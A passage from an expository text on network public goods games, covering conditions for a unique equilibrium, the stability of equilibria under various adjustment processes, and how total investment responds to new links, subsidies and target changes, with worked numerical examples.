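With an upper limit on investment, an equilibrium again exists at any δ, because everyone's choice lies in a fixed range and Brouwer's theorem applies. If neither of the two people can invest more than 10, both invest 10. But a limit does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium. Targets can be negative, which means that even the first unit isn't worth investing for someone whose neighbours invest nothing, as with learning a messaging system that nobody else uses. With targets of −1, δ = −2 and a limit of 10, the two people are in equilibrium when both invest 0, both invest 1, or both invest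 10. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the eigenvalue condition still guarantees a single equilibrium when there is a limit.

### One-way links

The potential function relies on symmetry. The term −δxy can stand for both Asha's and Ravi's payoffs only if each affects the other equally. Naghizadeh and Liu use a different method for networks without this symmetry. They write the search for an equilibrium as a linear complementarity problem, a standard type of problem in optimisation. The task is to find investments x and surpluses w, none of them negative, such that

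w = (I + δG)x − t, and for each person either x_i or w_i is zero.

The surplus w_i is how far the person's own investment plus what they receive exceeds their target, so only inactive people can have one.

Existing theorems show that, with one-way links and links of any strength, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every set of targets if and only if I + δG is a P-matrix. This means that for every group of people, from one person to the whole network, the part of I + δG covering only that group has a positive determinant. For a single person the determinant is 1. For a pair it is 1 − δ²g_ij g_ji, which is positive if a change in one person's investment comes back to them through the other person smaller than it started.

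The condition explains why the one-way cycles in the last section behaved differently. In a one-way cycle of three, every smaller group has a determinant of 1, and the whole cycle has a determinant of 1 + δ³. Both are positive for every δ above zero, so Asha, Ravi and Meera always have exactly one equilibrium. In a one-way cycle of four, the whole cycle has a determinant of 1 − δ⁴, which is zero at δ = 1, where the continuum of equilibria appeared. If a network has no cycles, every determinant is 1, so there is one equilibrium at any δ.

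Bramoullé and colleagues also give a condition for one-way links, which replaces each pair of entries g_ij and g_ji with their average and then applies the eigenvalue test. This condition is easier to check but covers fewer cases. Suppose ten farmers all learn from an eleventh, who learns from nobody. This network has no cycles, so it has only one equilibrium for any δ, but the test guarantees this only for δ below 0.63.

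Checking every group takes too long in a large network, because each extra person doubles the number of groups. Naghizadeh and Liu note a simpler sufficient condition. There is only one equilibrium if, for each person, δ times the total strength of the links to those they depend on is below 1, counting all strengths as positive. For example, when δ = 0.2 and every link has strength 1, the condition holds if nobody depends on more than four others.

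### Best replies that are not straight lines

Each person in Allouch's model divides an income between private spending and the public good, as in the 1986 model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. A person benefits from neighbours' provision as much as from their own, so it works like extra income that can only be spent on the public good. If people would spend a share s of an extra unit of income on the good, they cut their own provision by 1 − s when neighbours provide one more unit. This replacement rate plays the role of δ, but it can vary with income and from person to person.

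Allouch proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if, for everyone and at every income,

1 − 1/|λmin(G)| < s < 1.

The right-hand inequality means that people spend some of any extra income on private goods. The left-hand inequality means that the replacement rate is always below 1/|λmin(G)|.

The proof needs no potential function. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Let d_i be the difference between person i's investments in the two, and D_i the difference between their neighbours' totals. People invest less where their neighbours invest more, so d_i and D_i have opposite signs unless one is zero. The size of d_i is at most a times the size of D_i, where a is the highest replacement rate. It follows that d_i² ≤ −a d_i D_i for each person, and adding these up gives

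Σ_i d_i² + a Σ_i d_i D_i ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the expression that determined the curvature of φ, with a in place of δ. If a is below 1/|λmin(G)|, this expression is positive unless every d_i is zero, so x and y must be the same equilibrium.

When everyone is linked, |λmin(G)| is 1, and the condition requires only that people spend part of any extra income on each kind of good, which is the 1986 result. Allouch acknowledges that the permitted range can be small in other networks. It shrinks whenever two people in a connected network aren't linked. The network then contains three people in a line, so |λmin(G)| is at least √2, and everyone must spend more than 29% of any extra income on the public good. In the complete bipartite network of six people, they must spend more than two thirds. Few real public goods take up so much of people's extra income. If these six people have equal incomes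 and always spend half on the public good, their best replies are straight lines with δ = 0.5, and the network has several equilibria.

Other work starts from payoffs instead of best replies. Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, uses variational inequalities, a branch of optimisation that needs neither a potential function nor a particular formula. If x is an equilibrium and y is any other set of allowed investments, then

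Σ_i (y_i − x_i) m_i(x) ≤ 0,

where m_i(x) is what one more unit of investment is worth to player i at x. Nobody can gain by starting to move towards y. There can be only one equilibrium if Σ_i (x_i − y_i)(m_i(x) − m_i(y)) is below zero for any two different sets of investments. The proof is the one given above for φ, with the m_i in place of its slopes.

Melo assumes that payoffs are smooth and strictly concave in a player's own investment, that investments have an upper limit, and that links run both ways. Let A be the smallest amount by which a further unit of a player's own investment lowers m_i, and B the largest amount by which a neighbour's does. With substitutes, there is one equilibrium if

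|λmin(G)| < A/B.

In the linear-quadratic game, A is 1 and B is δ, which gives the familiar condition. In the snow-clearing game, A is 2 because both the benefit and the cost are curved. B is γ, the share of a neighbour's effort that benefits a resident.

This condition is reliable when all links are equally strong. Melo also applies it to links of different strengths, but there it can hold even when there is more than one equilibrium. Suppose three people are all linked, with strength 0.9 between the second person and each of the others, and 0.1 between the first and the third. The lowest eigenvalue of a triangle is −1 and A/B is 1/0.9, so the condition holds. But if the second person's target is 1.5 and the others' are 1, there are two equilibria. In one, the second person invests 1.5 and the others invest nothing. In the other, the first and third invest 0.91 each and the second invests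 nothing. The weak link makes the triangle nearly two-sided, and only an eigenvalue calculated from the actual strengths, here about −1.22, reflects this.

Parise and Ozdaglar (2019), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use the same mathematics to compare three measures of a network: the lowest eigenvalue, the spectral norm and the infinity norm. With two-way links, the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, as in the contraction condition. The infinity norm is the largest total strength of any one person's links. Parise and Ozdaglar identify which conditions on these measures guarantee that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique, that players' adjustments lead to it, and that it changes gradually as the game changes.

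### Costs that rise with investment

Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, argue that the cost of each further unit of investment often rises. Their example is an encyclopedia article, whose first lines are easy to write but which takes expertise to check and deepen once it is long. In their model, each player's payoff is a concave benefit from a weighted total of investments, minus a convex cost of their own investment. Links can be one-way, and they can help or harm. Because each player's investment has a lower and an upper limit, an equilibrium always exists.

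Cheng and colleagues give three sets of conditions for it to be unique. Roughly, it is enough that

- the effects between players are small compared with how quickly each player's own net benefit levels off,
- or everyone benefits almost equally from everyone's investment and has nearly the same benefit function,
- or the matrix of effects is close to a symmetric one that meets the eigenvalue condition, and benefits are much more curved than costs.

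If costs are linear and links run both ways, the last of these reduces to the condition of Bramoullé and colleagues.

With rising costs, however, these conditions can be much stricter than necessary. For the snow-clearing game on a ring of four, the condition on small effects guarantees a single equilibrium when γ is below 1/2. But δ is only γ/2 in that game and |λmin| is 2, so the ordinary eigenvalue condition guarantees a single equilibrium for every γ below 1.

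Cheng and colleagues also apply their results to a random network of n people with quadratic benefits and costs, in which each possible one-way link exists with probability p/n. If each of 100 people depends on two others on average, their condition requires the cost function to be about 102 times as curved as the benefit function, and it then guarantees uniqueness with a probability of at least 1/2. Under the simple rule on the total strength of each person's links, if nobody depends on more than seven others, which is likely in such a network, a cost function more than six times as curved as the benefit function makes uniqueness certain.

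When links run both ways and investments are substitutes, Allouch's argument also works for rising costs. Players then cut back by only part of what their neighbours provide, as in the snow-clearing game. So if a player enjoys a share γ of each neighbour's investment, the replacement rate is never above γ. If γ is below 1/|λmin(G)|, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the shape of the rising cost.

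## Which equilibria survive small disturbances?

When a game has several equilibria, some are more likely to last than others. An equilibrium is stable if people's responses return the group to it after any small enough disturbance, such as a farmer misjudging how much a neighbour has sown or losing part of a plot to a flood. At an unstable equilibrium, people's responses can make a small disturbance larger until the group ends up somewhere else.

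Everyone in the game chooses only once, so studying stability requires an added assumption about how people adjust over time. The usual one is that they respond to what their neighbours are doing now, without trying to predict what those neighbours will do next.

### Gradual changes and sudden ones

Bramoullé and colleagues let everyone move continuously towards their best reply. If f_i(x) is player i's best reply to the current investments, then

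dx_i/dt = f_i(x) − x_i.

The left-hand side is the rate at which player i's investment changes. Players adjust faster the further they are from their best reply, and they stop when they reach it. Investments therefore stay constant exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium.

At δ = 0.5, Asha and Ravi each invest 2/3 at equilibrium. If Asha invests 0.1 more than this and Ravi 0.1 less, the disturbance shrinks at rate 1 − δ = 0.5. If both invest 0.1 more, it shrinks at rate 1 + δ = 1.5, three times as fast, because each cuts back in response to the other's excess as well as their own.

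Alternatively, everyone could jump to their best reply at the same moment, round after round, which makes some equilibria harder to return to. In the last section's example of four people, all linked, these jumps never reach the only equilibrium of 0.4 each when δ = 0.5. Even if they all start at 0.41, the disturbance grows by half every round. With continuous adjustment, they start moving down towards their best reply of 0.385, but that best reply rises as they invest less, and investment and best reply meet at 0.4.

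Between these extremes, people can close part of the gap in each round. In this example, the group returns to equilibrium as long as everyone closes less than 80% of the gap each time. Bramoullé and colleagues note that an equilibrium that is stable when everyone jumps is almost always stable under continuous adjustment, but not the reverse. Continuous adjustment is therefore a more lenient standard, and it fits cases where people change their habits or budgets slowly.

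### The eigenvalue test

Suppose first that every inactive person in an equilibrium is strictly inactive, meaning that their neighbours' investments give them more than their target. After a small disturbance, they still have no reason to invest and return to zero, so whether the equilibrium survives depends only on the active people.

Let ε_i be the distance of active person i from their equilibrium investment. Their neighbours' changes shift their best reply by −δ Σ_j g_ij ε_j, so ε_i changes at the speed

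−ε_i − δ Σ_j g_ij ε_j.

If the changes follow a pattern that belongs to an eigenvalue λ of the network among active people, the sum equals λε_i, and the speed becomes −(1 + δλ)ε_i. The pattern fades if 1 + δλ is above zero and grows if it is below zero. Every disturbance is a mixture of such patterns, so all disturbances fade exactly when the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue does. Bramoullé and colleagues' test follows: the equilibrium is stable if and only if

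|λmin(G_A)| < 1/δ,

where G_A contains only the links among the active people. This is the uniqueness condition from the last section, applied to a smaller network.

When everyone in the line of four is active at δ = 0.8, the relevant network is the whole line. Its lowest eigenvalue is −1.618, which is larger in magnitude than 1/δ = 1.25, so the equilibrium fails the test. If the second person invests a little less and the third a little more, the second receives more from neighbors and wants to cut back further, while the third receives less and wants to invest still more. The disturbance grows at a rate of about 0.29, doubling every 2.4 units of time, until the second person stops investing.

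In the equilibrium where the second person is inactive, the active people are one isolated person and one linked pair. The lowest eigenvalue of their network is −1, within the limit. The inactive person receives 1.24, more than the target of 1, so this lopsided equilibrium and its mirror image are both stable.

The same calculation settles other examples from earlier sections:

| Network and δ | Who is active | \|λmin\| among them | 1/δ | Stable? |
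| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Line of four, 0.5** | Everyone | 1.62 | 2 | Yes |
| **Line of four, 0.8** | Everyone | 1.62 | 1.25 | No |
| **Line of four, 0.8** | All but the second person | 1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| **Star of four, 0.7** | The three outer people | 0 | 1.43 | Yes |
| **Prism, 0.6** | Everyone | 2 | 1.67 | No |
| **Prism, 0.6** | Four people who form a line | 1.62 | 1.67 | Yes |

At almost every δ, all inactive people are strictly inactive. In the exceptional cases, someone inactive receives exactly their target, and the slightest drop in their neighbours' investment makes them start investing. Bervoets and Faure show that the equilibrium is still stable if the network passes the test with these borderline people counted as active. For example, in a line of five at δ = 0.5, the investments are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and both inactive people receive exactly 1. With them counted as active,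 the test applies to the whole line, where |λmin| is 1.73, below the limit of 2, so the equilibrium is stable.

Stable equilibria are also the strict peaks of the potential function. For almost every δ, the function's highest point is a strict peak, so a stable equilibrium exists. If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is stable.

### Why strong interaction leaves someone at zero

If everyone is active, the stability test applies to the whole network. So when |λmin(G)| is above 1/δ, every stable equilibrium has at least one person who invests nothing.

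The adjustment stops because investments cannot fall below zero. In the line of four at δ = 0.8, the second and third people's investments move apart until one of them reaches zero. That person then no longer reacts to small changes, so their links stop passing disturbances on. Removing people from the active network never makes its lowest eigenvalue more negative, and once enough have dropped out, the rest can settle. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that if investments could be negative, a game with strong interaction would have no stable equilibrium. In the line, the disturbance would keep growing.

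Bramoullé and colleagues also show that if A is the set of active people in a stable equilibrium, no other equilibrium has an active set that lies entirely inside A. A stable equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test on A, so a game played only among the members of A has just one equilibrium, and any equilibrium with a smaller active set inside A would be a second equilibrium of that game. This result often shows that an equilibrium is unstable without any calculation of eigenvalues. In the complete bipartite network of six at δ = 0.4, for example, there are equilibria in which only one side invests, so the equilibrium in which everyone invests is unstable.

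All six people in that network have the same target and the same kind of position, yet in both of its stable equilibria only three of them invest. Economists often look only for equilibria in which identical people behave identically, and Bramoullé and colleagues warn against this because such an equilibrium may not survive a small mistake. The model doesn't determine which side ends up investing, because that depends on the disturbance.

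### When a neighbour's investment fully replaces one's own

At δ = 1, the active network must have |λmin| below 1. Any link between two active people would raise it to at least 1, so no two active people can be linked, and each must invest the full target. Free-riders must receive more than the target, so each needs at least two investing neighbours.

Bramoullé and Kranton reached the same rule in 2007 for the case where everyone switches to their best reply at the same time. Suppose a free-rider, Ravi, relies on one specialist, Asha, whose investment slips from 1 to 0.99. In the next round, Ravi invests the missing 0.01 while Asha goes back to 1. Then Asha sees Ravi's 0.01 and cuts back to 0.99, while Ravi sees Asha's 1 and stops. They repeat this forever. If Ravi had a second investing neighbour, he would still receive almost 2 units and wouldn't react to Asha's slip, so she would go back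 to 1 and stay there.

In the star of four, the equilibrium in which the three outer people invest is stable, because the centre has three investing neighbours. The equilibrium in which only the centre invests is unstable. If the centre cuts back by 0.01 and people then take turns to respond, each outer person adds 0.01, so the centre receives 0.03 and increases its total cut to 0.03. Each outer person then adds another 0.02, and the centre's total cut triples again, to 0.09. This continues until the centre invests nothing and only the outer people invest.

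In the circle of four, both equilibria in which two opposite people invest are stable, since each free-rider sits between two investors. The third equilibrium, in which everyone invests 1/3, is unstable.

No equilibrium on a line of four people passes the stability test. If the first and third people invest, the fourth has only one investing neighbour, which is too few. If the first and fourth invest, the second and third have only one each. Many other networks also have no equilibrium that passes at δ = 1, so the test doesn't help choose among their equilibria.

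### Judging whole sets of equilibria

When δ = 1 and two people, Asha and Ravi, are linked, every split of one unit between them is an equilibrium. Suppose each invests 0.5 and Asha then goes up to 0.6. Under continuous adjustment, both cut back at the same speed until the total is 1 again, which leaves Asha at 0.55 and Ravi at 0.45. They don't return to the original split, and the same happens at every other split, so no single equilibrium is stable. However, the pair always ends up at some split of one unit.

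Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether a whole connected set of equilibria is stable. The set is stable if adjustment from any point close enough to it leads back to some point in the set. By this standard, the splits between Asha and Ravi form a stable set.

They prove that, at δ = 1, a connected set of equilibria is stable exactly when

- it contains at least one specialized equilibrium, and
- in each of its specialized equilibria, every specialist forms a clique with the free-riders who have no other investing neighbour. A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

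To see why the clique matters, suppose Asha and Meera both rely on Ravi's testing alone. If he cuts back by 0.01 and the two women aren't linked, each of them adds 0.01. Ravi receives 0.02, so he cuts back further, and the change grows as it did in the star. If Asha and Meera are linked, they need to add only 0.01 between them. Ravi then receives 0.01, exactly the amount he cut, so he has no reason to cut further.

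All the equilibria of the line of four belong to one connected set, which runs from investments of 1, 0, 1, 0 through 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1. In each of these three specialized equilibria, each specialist has at most one free-rider who relies on them alone, and any such pair forms a clique because the two are linked. The whole set is therefore stable, although no single equilibrium in it is. Total investment is 2 throughout the set, so a small disturbance can change who invests but has no lasting effect on how much the group invests.

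By contrast, the continuum in the circle of six is unstable. It includes the equilibrium with investments of 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where each specialist has two free-riding neighbors who are not linked to each other and rely on that specialist alone. The stable equilibria of this circle are the two in which every other person invests.

A stable set always exists. At δ = 1, Bervoets and Faure find one by starting from a largest independent set. No member of this set can have two unlinked free-riders who rely on that member alone, because replacing the member with those two would give a larger independent set. So a specialized equilibrium with the most investors always belongs to a stable set.

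A network can have more than one stable set of equilibria. In one of Bervoets and Faure's examples, eight people invest a total of 4 in one stable equilibrium and a total of 3 in every equilibrium of another stable set. Bervoets and Faure counted the stable sets in every connected network of four to ten people. Five of the six four-person networks have just one, the exception being the circle. Among ten-person networks, 68% have just one and a few have as many as six. They don't know whether the share with just one keeps falling in larger networks.

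These results rely on gradual adjustment. When three people are all linked, the set of all splits of one unit stops being stable if, in each round, everyone closes two thirds or more of the gap between their current investment and their best response. If they close 80% of it and start with equal investments, they end up alternating between 0.625 each and 0.125 each, and neither is an equilibrium. Equilibria in which every free-rider has two investing neighbours are stable for any step size. Bervoets and Faure also find that the stable sets are the same as under continuous adjustment if people revise one at a time in random order, or if everyone's steps shrink over time in a suitable way.

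### One-way links

Huang and colleagues also study stability at δ = 1 when links run one way. Under the strict standard, in which everyone adjusts fully at the same time, they find that only specialized equilibria can be stable.

Someone who invests only part of the target must depend on somebody else who also invests only part of it, who in turn depends on a third, and so on. The chain has to come back to someone already in it, forming a cycle. Each person in the cycle passes a neighbour's change on in full, so a small disturbance can keep travelling round it forever.

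In the one-way cycle of three from an earlier section, Asha, Ravi and Meera each invest 0.5 at their only equilibrium. If Asha raises her investment to 0.6, Meera, who sees Asha's field, lowers hers to 0.4. Ravi, who sees Meera's field, then goes up to 0.6, and Asha goes down to 0.4 in response. The disturbance never shrinks, so this network has no stable equilibrium by Huang and colleagues' standard.

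This result depends on people jumping all the way to their best reply. If each farmer closes only part of the gap in each round, however large, the disturbance dies out and all three return to 0.5. The same happens under continuous adjustment. So for odd one-way cycles, the case for considering only specialized equilibria is weaker than the theorem implies.

With one-way links, a specialized equilibrium is still stable if every free-rider depends on at least two specialists, but this condition is no longer necessary. Suppose Ravi learns only from Asha, and she learns from nobody. In equilibrium she invests 1 and he invests 0. If she slips to 0.99, he may briefly add 0.01, but she doesn't learn from him, so she goes back to 1 and he goes back to 0. With two-way links the condition is also necessary, because a free-rider's response changes the specialist's choice.

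Huang and colleagues also show that their elimination method, which sets aside people whose choices are already determined, does not change whether an equilibrium is stable. If the method sets everyone aside, the equilibrium is stable, as with the villages on a river that each benefit from cleaning just upstream. After any disturbance, the first village returns to its equilibrium choice after one round, the second after two, and so on downstream. In Huang and colleagues' eight-person example, the method leaves two people who depend on each other. A disturbance can pass back and forth between them forever, as with Asha and Ravi, so neither of the network's specialized equilibria is stable.

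### One person at a time, in random order

People rarely all revise their choices at the same moment. Misiak and Dziubiński study a process in which, at each step, a randomly chosen person switches to their best reply. They find that an equilibrium with strictly inactive free-riders is stable in this process exactly when |λmin(G_A)| is below 1/δ, the same condition as for continuous adjustment.

They also work out how fast the group gets there. If a round is n steps, so that each of the n people revises once per round on average, the distance from a stable equilibrium eventually shrinks at least as fast as

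e^{−(1 + δλmin(G_A))T},

where T is the number of rounds. The exponent contains the same 1 + δλ as before. In the line of four with everyone active, the distance at least halves about every 4 rounds at δ = 0.5, but the guarantee is only about every 24 rounds at δ = 0.6, close to the threshold of 0.618. Above the threshold the lopsided equilibria take over, and the halving time is about 3.5 rounds at δ = 0.8 and 69 rounds at δ = 0.99.

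Groups can also be slow to leave an equilibrium that is barely unstable. In a line of six people, the equilibrium with everyone active becomes unstable at about δ = 0.55496. In a simulation at δ = 0.555, people moved away from it so slowly that the program stopped and recorded a state that was not a stable equilibrium.

The eigenvalues of the whole network are not enough to predict how quickly investment settles. A star of five people and a circle of four with a fifth, unlinked person both have the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2, so for both the guarantee of a single equilibrium ends at δ = 0.5. In Misiak and Dziubiński's simulations, the circle took much longer to settle when δ was near 0.5, but the star did not. The centre of the star stops investing once δ reaches 0.25. The outer people have no links to one another, so once the centre is inactive, each reaches their final investment the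 next time they revise. In the circle, everyone stays active up to δ = 0.5, and the slowest disturbance hardly shrinks as δ approaches that value.

#### Late switches

A group can also look settled when it isn't. For δ between 0.5 and 1, the only equilibrium in a line of five is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the first few revisions lead to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The middle person receives almost 2 and invests nothing, so the two people on each side adjust only to each other. Their investments slowly approach 0.5025 each, and the middle person's supply falls towards 0.995, just short of the target of 1. After roughly 500 rounds in which almost nothing seems to change, the middle person starts to invest, the others respond, and the group moves to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

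Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. In 10,000 simulated runs on the line of five, about 21% took this slow route. They prove that the chance of a reshuffle is at least 8% for any δ between 0.5 and 1, and that the delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

One reshuffle can set off another. By joining copies of the line of five, Misiak and Dziubiński build networks with any number of reshuffles in a row. They show that for any δ between about 0.618 and 1, and any length of time, there is a network on which the set of active people takes longer than that, on average, to become fixed. Reshuffles also occurred in random networks of 100 people with ten links each, including three in a row in one run at δ = 0.99.

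With moderate interaction, random networks settle slowly for a different reason. Many differently shaped groups can stay active, and they keep disturbing one another. In one run with 100 people, five links each and δ = 0.35, most people were close to their final investment by about round 100, but somebody was still switching between active and inactive around round 300.

#### Separate cliques

Misiak and Dziubiński prove that when δ is between about 0.618 and 1, the active people in every stable equilibrium form cliques, with no links between one clique and another. An active person with no active neighbour counts as a clique of one.

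For δ above 0.707, this follows from the eigenvalue test. As the last section explained, any connected group that isn't a clique has a |λmin| of at least √2, which is greater than 1/δ. Between 0.618 and 0.707, a few other shapes pass the test, including the line of three, but each has at least one member who would not want to invest. In the line of three, for example, the middle person stops investing once δ reaches 0.5.

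In a clique of k people with targets of 1, each member invests 1/(1 + (k − 1)δ). Someone outside who is linked to all of them receives kδ/(1 + (k − 1)δ), which is below 1 when δ < 1. Every inactive person must therefore have neighbours in at least two cliques. This corresponds to the rule at δ = 1 that each free-rider needs two investing neighbours. Raising δ increases what inactive people receive from the cliques, so an active group that is stable at one δ in this range stays stable at every higher δ below 1.

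Even so, a large network rarely has just one stable equilibrium. In a line with δ between 0.618 and 1, the active people in a stable equilibrium are either alone or in linked pairs, with one inactive person between neighbouring groups and never two pairs in a row. The number of stable equilibria in a line of n people, e_n, satisfies e_n = e_{n−2} + e_{n−5} and grows by about 24% with each extra person. A line of 20 people has 45 stable equilibria, and a line of 100 has about a billion.

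## What happens to investment when a link, a cost or an income changes?

Comparative statics means comparing a game's equilibria before and after a change, such as a new link or a lower cost. This is hard when investments are substitutes, because when one person invests more, their neighbours invest less, and the people beyond them then invest more.

In the line of four with targets of 1 and δ = 0.5, investments are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose seed gets cheaper for the first person, whose target rises to 1.1. Investments become 0.96, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.76, changes of +0.16, −0.12, +0.08 and −0.04. In a network with loops, increases and decreases reach the same person by different routes, and it's hard to see which will be larger.

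Multiple equilibria add to the difficulty. If δ in this line rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the first person's investment goes from 0.81 to either 1 or 0.59, depending on which of the two uneven equilibria the group reaches.

### Why a new link can't raise the highest total

Bramoullé and colleagues avoid the problem of several equilibria by comparing only the highest total investment that any equilibrium reaches. They prove that if everyone has the same target, adding a link or raising δ never increases this highest total. The proof uses the potential function φ from the section on uniqueness:

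1. With targets of 1, each active person's investment plus δ times their neighbours' total equals 1. Putting this into φ shows that, at any equilibrium, φ is exactly half of total investment.
2. The highest point of φ is always an equilibrium, so it is the equilibrium with the highest total.
3. A new link between i and j subtracts δx_i x_j from φ, and a higher δ makes the terms for existing links larger. Since investments can't be negative, φ falls or stays the same everywhere.
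4. The highest value of φ therefore can't rise, so the highest total can't rise either.

A similar result holds for any stable equilibrium. After a small enough increase in δ, the group's total near that equilibrium doesn't rise.

Some people can still invest more when a link is added. At δ = 0.4, four people in a line invest 0.81, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.81. If the two people at the ends form a link, the line becomes a circle and everyone invests 0.56. The total falls from 2.58 to 2.22, but the two middle people invest more because their neighbours at the ends have cut back.

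One person's investment can also fall and then rise again as δ grows. In the star of four, each outer person invests 1 when δ is 0, 0.91 when it is 0.2, and 1 again once δ reaches 1/3 and the centre stops investing. Total investment falls over this range, from 4 to 3.18 to 3.

Adding a link can raise the lowest total investment possible in equilibrium. For two separate stars at δ = 1, each with a centre linked to three outer people, the lowest total is 2, with each centre investing 1 and the outer people nothing. If the centres become neighbours, they can't both invest 1. In at least one star, the three outer people must then each invest 1 instead, so the lowest total rises to 4. The highest total stays at 6, because neither centre invests in that equilibrium.

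When targets differ, the proof covers a weighted total, Σ t_i x_i, which gives more weight to investment by people with higher targets. The unweighted total can rise when people add a link, as an example below shows.

### Local and distant research partners

The result for totals doesn't show who will invest, which depends on where the new links go. In the earlier example of two towns with four research firms each, the firms add four links to two separate rings. Either all four links connect the towns, or two connect the towns and each town adds one link between its own firms.

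At δ = 0.4 and with targets of 1, the stable outcomes are:

| Network | Who does research | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate rings | All eight firms, 0.56 each | 4.44 |
| All four new links between towns | Four firms, 1 each | 4.00 |
| Two new links between towns, one within each | All eight firms, 0.45 each | 3.64 |

Both sets of links reduce total research, as the general result implies. When all four links run between the towns, the network splits into two groups with no links within either group. Each group contains two firms from each town, so each town keeps two active firms and two that rely on others. Placing the links inside the towns instead prevents this split.

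The contrast appears only for δ between 1/3 and about 0.45. Below 1/3, every firm invests 1/(1 + 3δ) in both networks. Above 0.45, the equilibrium in which all firms invest equally is unstable in the second network too.

Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that strengthening local links would also spread experiments with new crops more widely. In this example, however, total research falls as it spreads more widely. The result depends on the new cross-town links making the network exactly two-sided, which real partnerships would rarely do.

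### Whose target matters for the total

A government that wants more investment might subsidise the people who currently invest nothing. Bervoets and Makihara (2025), in *Public Goods in Networks: Comparative Statics Results*, show that this can reduce total investment. Their method gives each person i a weight z_i, which measures how much the group's total changes when that person's target rises by one unit. The weights solve

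z_i + δ Σ_j g_ji z_j = 1,

where the sum covers only active people j who depend on person i.

Suppose person i invests one more unit. That adds 1 to the total, but everyone who depends on i now needs δ less, which has the same effect as lowering their targets by δ. Each of those cuts changes the total by −δ times that person's weight.

The equations for the weights resemble those for investment, except that every target is 1 and the links run the other way, from each person to those they influence. Unlike investment, a weight can be negative. The weights depend on the network and on who is active, but not on the size of anyone's target.

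If all targets are 1 and links run both ways, the weights of active people satisfy the same equations as their investments, so each active person's weight equals their investment. Raising an active person's target therefore raises the total, provided that no inactive person starts to invest. An inactive person's weight is 1 minus what they receive from neighbours. A strictly inactive person receives more than 1, so their weight is negative.

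In a star of four at δ = 0.5, subsidising the centre can lower total investment. Without the subsidy, the outer people invest 1 each and the centre, who receives 1.5 from them, invests nothing. If a subsidy raises the centre's target to 1.6, the centre invests 0.4, each outer person cuts back from 1 to 0.8, and the total falls from 3 to 2.8. For each unit the centre invests, the three outer people each invest half a unit less, a combined cut of 1.5 units.

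With a larger subsidy, the total keeps falling until the centre's target reaches 2, where the centre invests 2 and the outer people stop investing. Beyond that point the total rises again, so subsidising a free-rider can raise total investment. Here, though, the total passes its original level of 3 only when the subsidy raises the centre's target above 3, more than triple its original level.

### A network of six people

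When targets differ, being active no longer guarantees a positive weight. Bervoets and Makihara give an example with δ = 0.5 and six people. Persons 1 and 2 are linked only to person 3, who is also linked to person 4. Persons 4, 5 and 6 are all linked to one another.

| Person | Target | Investment | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −2 |
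| 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |

Persons 3 and 4 both invest and both have three neighbours, but their weights have opposite signs. A planner who knew only how many neighbours each person had could easily subsidise the wrong one. The next table gives the equilibrium after four different changes:

| Change in target | Investments of persons 1 to 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
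| None | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0, 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Person 4: 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.36, 0.56, 0.08, 0.22, 0, 0.44 | 1.66 |
| Person 3: 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.26, 0.06, 0, 0.52 | 1.58 |
| Person 6: 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.26, 0.04, 0, 0.56 | 1.60 |
| Person 5: 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30, 0, 0.17, 0.47 | 1.63 |

When person 3's target rises by 0.01, their investment rises by 0.06, because their three neighbours invest less and person 3 responds by investing more. The neighbours' cuts total 0.10, and person 6 makes up only 0.02 of this.

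Person 6 has a weight of zero, which Bervoets and Makihara call being neutral. Raising this person's target changes the investment of all five active people but leaves their total investment the same. Bervoets and Makihara also prove that changing whom a neutral person depends on leaves everyone's weight the same, provided nobody else becomes active or inactive.

Person 5 also has a weight of zero, but the total rises in the last row because the set of active people changes. Person 5 starts to invest and person 4 stops, and the increase comes entirely from person 4, whose weight is positive. In general, the direction of the change in the total is certain only if the person whose target rises and everyone who starts or stops investing have weights of the same sign.

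People usually invest more when their own target rises. Bervoets and Makihara prove this for any game that has exactly one equilibrium for every set of targets. In other games, a higher target can lower investment. In the earlier star with δ = 0.7, raising the centre's target from 2 to 2.05 shifts one equilibrium so that the centre invests 0.11 instead of 0.21. That equilibrium is unstable at both targets, so a real group would be unlikely to stay there. With two-way links, a small rise in an active person's target always raises their investment at a stable equilibrium, as long as nobody starts or stops investing.

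Economists had missed these reversals because they mostly studied groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Bervoets and Makihara show that no weight is negative in such groups, so raising anyone's target never lowers the total.

### Links, newcomers and public supply

The same weights apply to other changes, because each has the same effect as a change in targets. If Asha gains a link to someone who invests 0.4, her best reply falls by 0.4δ, just as if her target had fallen by that amount. The table gives Bervoets and Makihara's formulas for cases where nobody starts or stops investing. Here x and S are investments and neighbours' totals before the change.

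| Change | Effect on total investment |
| --- | --- |
| Several targets change, person i's by β_i | Σ β_i z_i |
| Active persons i and j form a two-way link | −δ(x_j z_i + x_i z_j), with weights from the new network |
| Person i's interaction strength rises by ε | −ε S_i z_i, with weights from the new network |
| A newcomer joins and invests y | −δy times the summed weights of the active people who depend on the newcomer, not counting y itself |
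| The state gives everyone B units of the good, without taxing them | −δB times the summed weights of all active people |

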